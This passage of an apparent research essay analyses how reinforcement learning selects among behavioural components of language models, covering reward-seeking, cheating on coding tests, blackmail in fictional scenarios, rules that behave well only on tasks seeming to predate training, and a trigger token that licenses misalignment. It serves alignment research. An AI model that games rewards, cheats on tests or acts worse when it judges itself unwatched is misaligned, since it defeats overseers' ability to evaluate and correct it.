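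These are simulations of equations, and they rest on strong assumptions: every reply is either reward-seeking or not, both approaches can eventually earn full reward, gains from different environments add up, and getting better at one approach never helps the other. The last assumption probably puts reward-seeking at a disadvantage, since a model that reasons about the grader still needs to know how to do the task. On the other hand, a reader's comment on the post suggests that drives specific to one context may lead a model to the most effective strategy there, which would make them easier to learn than general reasoning about reward.

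The same mathematics applies to any way of thinking that is useful in many environments, including harmless ones such as checking one's work as well as reward-seeking. It adds to the theory of selection the claim that diverse training favours general components, whether or not they produce good behaviour elsewhere. *Physics of RL* proposes testing this by directly measuring transfer and learning speed in language models with a known starting rate of reward-seeking.

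### How one update spreads to other prompts

Transfer is something that *Physics of RL* assumes. In a neural network it comes from shared parameters. As in the simplified network for Alice and Bob, an update carries over to another prompt to the extent that the two prompts share features. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, worked out the corresponding rule for the last layer of a language model, which computes a logit for every token from the features φ of the text so far. Suppose the model samples token v after a text with features φ′, and the reply earns a reward r. With learning rate η, the resulting change to the last layer moves the logit of token k after any other text by

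η r (1[k = v] − π(k)) (φ · φ′)

where 1[k = v] is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, and π(k) is the probability the model gave token k after the text with features φ′. If r and φ · φ′ are both positive, the logit of v rises and every other logit falls, whatever the new text is about.

Tomihari measured how closely the feature vectors of different texts align. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. So rewarding a token in one reply also makes it more likely in most other contexts. Tomihari argues that this concentrates the model's probabilities, because the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, and that it helps to explain why RL reduces variety. The argument is strongest when rewards are positive. GRPO and RLOO penalise below-average replies,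 which cancels part of the effect.

Changes to the layers before the last depend more on the particular text, and Tomihari argues that effective learning relies on them. The Alice and Bob experiment supports this. RL under tag A penalised Bob for writing a zero, yet the model came to write zeros on the questions tagged B, as Alice does. If the effect of the penalty had spread evenly, zeros would have become rarer under tag B too. The preference for a name spread from one tag to the other, but the effect of the penalty on zeros evidently did not spread enough to change Alice's rule.

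Sharing also connects successive stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small image-based agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most agents went through two stages of RL, each with a different goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. They computed one score per object for each agent, and these scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to compute them.

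After the second stage, agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the goals did share a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new one less. Brown and Young explain this by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum is high enough for the agent to pursue the goal reliably.

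In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn and a goal needs a total value of 4. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. A red ring then already has a value of 2, so training on it next adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring. The agent ends with 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring. If it had trained on the red ring alone, ring would have received 2. Training on the same two goals in reverse order would leave ring with 2 and cross with 1.

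Brown and Young fitted a fuller version of the model, which allows some features to be easier to learn than others, to 298 agents. Even when they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that left out the first stage did worse, but one that included both goals and not their order did almost as well as the full model, so the effects of order were real but small. All the agents used one type of network and one RL algorithm, and each training sequence had a single random seed, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to language models. If it does, the goals a model acquires in a late stage of RL will depend on which earlier goals already earn reward in that stage.

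## How could training select a component that also behaves well elsewhere?

RL gives the weight to whichever component earns the most reward on the training tasks, so developers who want it to select a different component can change those tasks. They can also train again as new tasks appear, raise the weight of a good component before RL begins, or alter the training prompts.

### A wider range of tasks

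A reliable component earns a on every kind of task. A conditional component earns slightly more, a + δ, on the usual training tasks and nothing on any others. If RL uses only the usual tasks, the conditional component wins. If a fraction f of the training tasks are of the other kind, the reliable component still earns a, but the conditional one earns only (1 − f)(a + δ). The reliable component then has the higher expected reward when

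f > δ / (a + δ)

With a = 0.6 and δ = 0.03, the threshold is 0.03/0.63, or about 5%. Carol, who answers 90% of questions under either tag, lost to Alice because RL used only tag A. Her a is 0.9 and her δ is 0.1, so she would have won if more than 10% of the training questions had carried tag B.

Passing the threshold determines which component training eventually selects, but just above it the two rewards are almost equal, so the shift is very slow. The times below are for a = 0.6 and δ = 0.03 under the ordinary gradient flow.

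| Share of other tasks | Reliable component's lead in reward | Time to go from 50% to 90% | Time to go from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0015 | 4,400 | 40,500 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 200 | 1,840 |
| 20% | 0.096 | 69 | 630 |

The added tasks must also be ones on which the conditional component behaves worse. If it earns b on them instead of nothing, the threshold becomes δ/(a + δ − b). At b = 0.5 that is 23%, and at b = 0.6 no amount of added tasks is enough, because the conditional component does at least as well as the reliable one on everything in training. Suppose instead that the conditional component earns nothing on one added task in ten and its usual a + δ on the other nine. The added tasks must then make up 48% of training. If it fails on only one in 25, even training on nothing but the added tasks would select it.

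A developer can easily miss this, because the obvious tasks to add are copies of a test the model failed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with models that chose blackmail in fictional scenarios with an incentive to misbehave. Training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on other methods. A component that behaves well only in scenarios of that type would produce this pattern.

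Less obvious additions worked better. Anthropic's RL tasks for harmlessness had mostly been plain chats containing a harmful request. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed to use. Scores on the tempting scenarios then improved somewhat faster during RL, although none of the training tasks asked the model to act on its own.

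Whether an added task changes the ranking of components also depends on the grader, because r_i is an average of rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* by replacing 5% of a model's RL data with difficult conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. The grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model scored higher than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and worse on 3.

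Training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness didn't significantly improve results on any of the ten evaluations checked, while rewarding the traits had improved results on seven of them. The new prompts alone therefore don't explain the improvement. In the mixture model, good and bad components presumably receive about the same reward for general helpfulness.

The gains also spread between subjects. With the 5% limited to health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding problems that nobody can solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. We would expect this if RL had either selected a component that behaves better in general or improved a component, and Jagadeesh and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. Their 5% matches the 5% threshold above by coincidence, because nobody has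 measured a or δ for the components of a real model.

Adding tasks can also fail to remove the conditional component. If the model can tell the added tasks from the usual ones, it can get more reward than either component would alone by using the conditional component on the usual tasks and the reliable one on the added tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic model learned to match strategy to problem in this way. In such a model, behaviour on a third kind of task depends on which of the two kinds the network groups it with. Added tasks should therefore work best when they look much like the usual ones, so that the weights stay shared.

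Many real uses are hard to grade. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that if gaps in task coverage turn out to cause failures with any frequency, AI companies should invest more in scalable oversight, meaning ways to give reliable rewards on arbitrary tasks. That recommendation assumes the mixture contains a component worth selecting. In their experiment with twenty components, each component answered under three of the six tags, so RL on all six tags would have left all twenty tied.

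### Training again on recent tasks

Even a training suite that covered everything users ask today would not contain next year's requests. One proposal is online training, which Vivek Hebbar described in 2025, where developers keep updating a model on recent tasks from real use. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model on which online training fails.

In one experiment, each science question began with a year from 2024 to 2027. The three components were Cutoff-2024, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026, each of which answers questions labelled up to the year in its name and refuses later ones. After SFT on transcripts that were 80% Cutoff-2024, 15% Cutoff-2025 and 5% Cutoff-2026, the model replied as Cutoff-2024 78% of the time. RL then ran for 500 steps on questions labelled 2025 and another 500 on questions labelled 2026.

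| Component | Share of SFT transcripts | Reward in first round (2025) | Reward in second round (2026) | Questions labelled 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff-2024 | 80% | 0 | 0 | refuses |
| Cutoff-2025 | 15% | c | 0 | refuses |
| Cutoff-2026 | 5% | c | c | refuses |

Here c is how often a component is right when it answers. After the first round, 81% of replies came from Cutoff-2025, and after the second, 96% came from Cutoff-2026. Each round raised accuracy on the year it used, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, because the developers fix each failure only after it appears.

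In the first round, Cutoff-2026 answered questions from 2025 as well as Cutoff-2025 did, and it would have been the better choice for the following year. RL selected Cutoff-2025 because Cutoff-2026 started with a third as much weight, as amplification predicts. If the SFT proportions of these two components had been reversed, RL on 2025 should have selected Cutoff-2026 and improved answers for 2026 a year early. Including a few questions labelled 2026 in the first round would also have led RL to select Cutoff-2026, given time. Cutoff-2025 has no advantage on the 2025 questions, so δ is zero and any share of later questions is enough to favour Cutoff-2026.

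Only Cutoff-2026 could win the second round, but its speed depended on how much of it the first round had left. In the worked example of a tie, which started from the same proportions with c = 1, Cutoff-2026 has 7% when Cutoff-2025 has 81%. A second round starting there would take Cutoff-2026 to 90% by about t = 19. If the first round had continued to t = 1,000, Cutoff-2026 would have fallen to 0.6%, and the second round would have needed until about t = 96. Training longer on this year's tasks can therefore make it harder to adapt to next year's, with almost no gain in this year's score.

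No component answered questions from 2027, so no reweighting could have raised that score above zero. The zero follows from the construction and doesn't measure how often online training would fail in practice. Suppose instead that a fourth component answers questions from every year. It would earn the top reward in every round, but so would each component whose cutoff had not yet passed. Suppose also that the starting weights of the cutoff components halve with each later year, from 50% for 2024 to 0.8% for 2030, and that the component without a cutoff starts with 1%. Components that have tied in every round keep their relative order, so with one round of RL per year, the component without a cutoff would take the lead only in the sixth round, on tasks from 2030.

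#### Could this happen without anyone building it?

Barzdukas and colleagues had in mind a less artificial possibility, that a model might behave well on tasks that seem to date from before its training ended and pursue other goals on later ones. RL on newer tasks could leave this rule intact and change only the model's estimate of when its training ended.

RL might reward a model for learning what training tasks look like. One set of coding tasks may reward the model for passing the tests by any means, while another penalises tampering with them. A model that recognises which set a task belongs to can get more reward on both. It could use the same ability to recognise that a task belongs to neither set, and so probably comes from a real user.

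A single adjustable rule can produce the pattern. Suppose the log-odds that the model makes an honest effort on a task from year y are k(T − y), where T is its cutoff date and k measures how sharply it distinguishes dates. RL on this year's tasks raises T until the model makes an honest effort on 99% of them, or log-odds of 4.6. The log-odds for next year's tasks are then 4.6 − k, so the model still makes an honest effort on 93% of them if k = 2, but on fewer than 1% if k = 10.

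So developers could try to make it harder to tell when a task was written, and Barzdukas and colleagues recommend removing information about time from prompts if this kind of failure proves likely. That would lower k, although any mention of a new software version will still reveal a task's date. Training more often would also help. Even with k = 10, the rate of honest effort falls only to about 98% after a month, so monthly updates would prevent most of the damage. Neither measure would be enough if the model could distinguish live tasks from stored ones in some other way.

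There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern is common. It requires bad default behaviour that RL leaves untouched, but long RL often changes the components as well as their weights. Every round also rewards the simpler rule of behaving well whatever the date, so a rule with a cutoff can stay dominant only if it starts with more weight. Barzdukas and colleagues do not claim that their model works the same way as the one they imagine, and they leave the likelihood of such failures to later research.

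### Better starting weights

If the starting weights determine which of several equally rewarded policies RL selects, developers might do better to work on the model before RL. This is Geodesic Research's main project. The group argues that long RL on difficult tasks may be the most important source of bad behaviour in future models, and that such behaviour may be hard to remove. It works mainly on midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which a model learns from selected documents, and on the SFT just before RL.

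The theory supports this when the components earn equal reward or the run is short. If a bad component earns more reward than a good one, the good one's head start only delays being overtaken. The table shows how long a bad component that earns 0.05 more takes to catch up.

| Starting odds in favour of the good component | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 145 | 46 |
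| 100 to 1 | 1,090 | 92 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 10,100 | 138 |

Making the bad component ten times rarer at the start protects the good one for up to ten times as long under the ordinary gradient, but under the natural gradient it adds the same 46 units of time however rare the bad component already was. A plan that relies on starting weights therefore depends heavily on the training algorithm, which the people who prepare the model may not control.

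A KL penalty can preserve a good component's initial lead, because it ties the final odds to the starting odds. With a reward gap of 0.05 and β = 0.04, odds of 100 to 1 fall only to about 29 to 1, however long training continues. The same penalty would not help with a gap of 0.6. A good component can also keep its lead if the bad one is so rare that RL never samples it. The main Alice and Bob experiment generated 128,000 replies per run, so a component with a weight of one in a million would have had a 12% chance of appearing at least once, though a large commercial run generates far more replies.

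Geodesic Research wants models that don't try out bad patterns of thought during RL, that resist learning them when they do, and that don't carry them over to new situations. Only the first aim concerns the components' starting weights. The others require changes to the components or to how the network links one situation with another, which the theory of fixed components can't describe. Chance early in RL also matters when two components tie, so Geodesic suggested checking the first few steps of a run and restarting it if it starts badly.

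#### Do traits from before RL survive it?

Experiments in 2026 gave conflicting answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems during pre-training shifts a model's own behaviour in the same direction. Later training weakens the effect but does not remove it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger test with the same kind of documents. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI chose the good option, the second on 230,000 in which it chose the bad option, and the third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

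On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study. In ordinary chats, the two versions trained on the documents usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the version trained without them. On agentic tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

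This result doesn't fit the theory well. RL on mathematics should reward a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one equally, so under the ordinary gradient the difference between the versions should have grown, or at least lasted. Perhaps the documents changed the model's behavior only in scenarios like the ones they described, which left no general difference for RL to amplify. Or RL may have changed the components. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may have made AI safety more prominent to the model, which could explain why even the bad examples sometimes helped. It also notes that there may have been too few documents.

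Kutasov and colleagues got a more encouraging result by training models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With a large enough set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They then prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them using the constitution documents, and trained each with the same RL. The versions that behaved better before RL still behaved better after it.

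The difference may lie in what RL rewarded. Anthropic's RL used tasks that reward harmlessness, so it favoured the same behaviour as the documents. In OpenAI's RL, the reward didn't depend on that behaviour. The theory predicts that a good start will eventually fail if RL rewards the unwanted behaviour more, but neither study covers that case. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

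That case may be common. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that RL favours reasoning that pursues outcomes, because it rewards outcomes, and that this can change a model's character substantially. Geodesic Research says that nobody has seriously tested how well a model that starts with a good character can withstand this pressure. It has begun preparing large open models in different ways and then putting them through demanding RL. Geodesic has also proposed a cleaner test of amplification. Researchers could use SFT to add a harmless habit that doesn't affect reward, such as calling software bugs goblins, vary how often the model shows it, and measure how often it appears after RL.

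Early training can also change what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their specifications differed. The fine-tuning examples evidently fitted more than one set of values, and the earlier documents determined which set the model learned.

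### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

When training is likely to reinforce an unwanted behaviour, developers can use inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for that behaviour to the training prompts, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic applied this to coding with training prompts that asked for solutions that cheat on the tests, and found that the model did not learn to cheat when it wasn't asked to.

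With fixed components and shared weights, a new line in the prompt makes no difference unless some component responds to it. Suppose, therefore, that one component always cheats, another cheats only when the prompt contains a request to cheat, and a third fails at every task. As in Geodesic's example, honest work succeeds on 80% of the tasks and cheating succeeds on all of them.

| Component | Starting weight | Reward with ordinary prompts | Reward with prompts that ask for cheating |
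|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cheats only when asked | 15% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Fails | 80% | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary prompts, the component that always cheats earns the most reward and eventually wins. Adding the instruction to cheat lets the component that cheats only when asked earn the same reward, and the one with more weight then pulls ahead. With the weights and rewards of the worked example, the component that cheats only when asked has 81% of the weight by t = 10.2, and the one that always cheats has 7%. When the instruction is removed from the prompt, the component that cheats only when asked works honestly.

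On this account, inoculation and good starting weights depend on each other. The instruction removes the reward for cheating unasked, but training would still select the component that always cheats if it started with more weight than the other. The method also doesn't eliminate that component, which still produces 7% of the replies here and fades slowly. The selected component will cheat for anyone who asks, and perhaps also when a prompt merely resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues' trivia model, which gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions under its training prompt, may be an example.

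The effect can be quite selective in SFT. If every training reply is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the prompts include an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when that instruction is absent. A component that speaks Spanish when told to already fits the training replies' language, so training does little to favour one that always speaks it, whereas nothing in the prompts accounts for the capitals.

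#### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

In recontextualization, a method that Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues described in 2025, the model writes its replies under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour. Training then treats them as replies to a more permissive prompt.

To see the effect on the weights, let w_i be the weight of component i under the training prompt and w′_i its weight under the prompt that produced the replies. A reply comes from component i with probability w′_i, and its average reward is r_i. If the algorithm makes no correction for the switch, and each reply reveals its component, the average push on logit i is

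w′_i (r_i − R̄′), where R̄′ = Σ_j w′_j r_j

This is the usual gradient with w′ in place of w. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 and has 90% of the weight, while cheating earns 1.0 and has 10%. Ordinary training raises the cheating logit at a rate of 0.018. If a discouraging prompt cuts cheating to 1% of the replies, the rate falls to about 0.002. Cheating still gains because it earns more, but it gains about nine times more slowly. In this model, recontextualization delays the outcome, whereas inoculation can remove the reward difference that drives it.

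SFT has no reward to work against, and the average push on logit i is w′_i − w_i, so training moves the model's usual weights toward those it had under the sampling prompt. Kutasov and colleagues did something very similar when they had a model respond to tempting scenarios under a system prompt that told it, for instance, to be open and to respect rules, then deleted that prompt before training on the replies. With the best prompt, misbehaviour in the tests fell from 22% to about 3%.

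SFT on about 10,000 replies written without any special prompt, and filtered to keep only those that resisted the temptation, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. SFT favours a component to the extent that the replies are more probable under it than under the others, whichever component wrote them. Many of these replies ignored the chance to misbehave, which even a badly behaved component sometimes does. The replies written under the special prompt more often explained why misbehaving would be wrong, which is probably much stronger evidence for a well-behaved component. Kutasov and colleagues likewise conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions.

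#### Marking off a part of training

*Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests labelling the tasks that train skills, so that a model can learn to compete hard under the label without becoming more ruthless elsewhere. But the tags in the Alice and Bob experiment were labels of this kind, and they did not confine the effects of RL. A label will confine the effects of training only if the network already treats it as important.

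Midtraining might supply that importance. Young, who also worked on the maze experiments, describes a project that trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a special mode, indicated by a newly invented token, in which AI systems can be misaligned although they are aligned outside it. Young reports that this allowed misalignment to generalise selectively. The project used the documents to add a conditional policy to the mixture, so that training could reinforce bad behaviour under the token without spreading it. The model then contains a component meant to misbehave whenever the token appears, and the model's safety depends on nothing else triggering that component.
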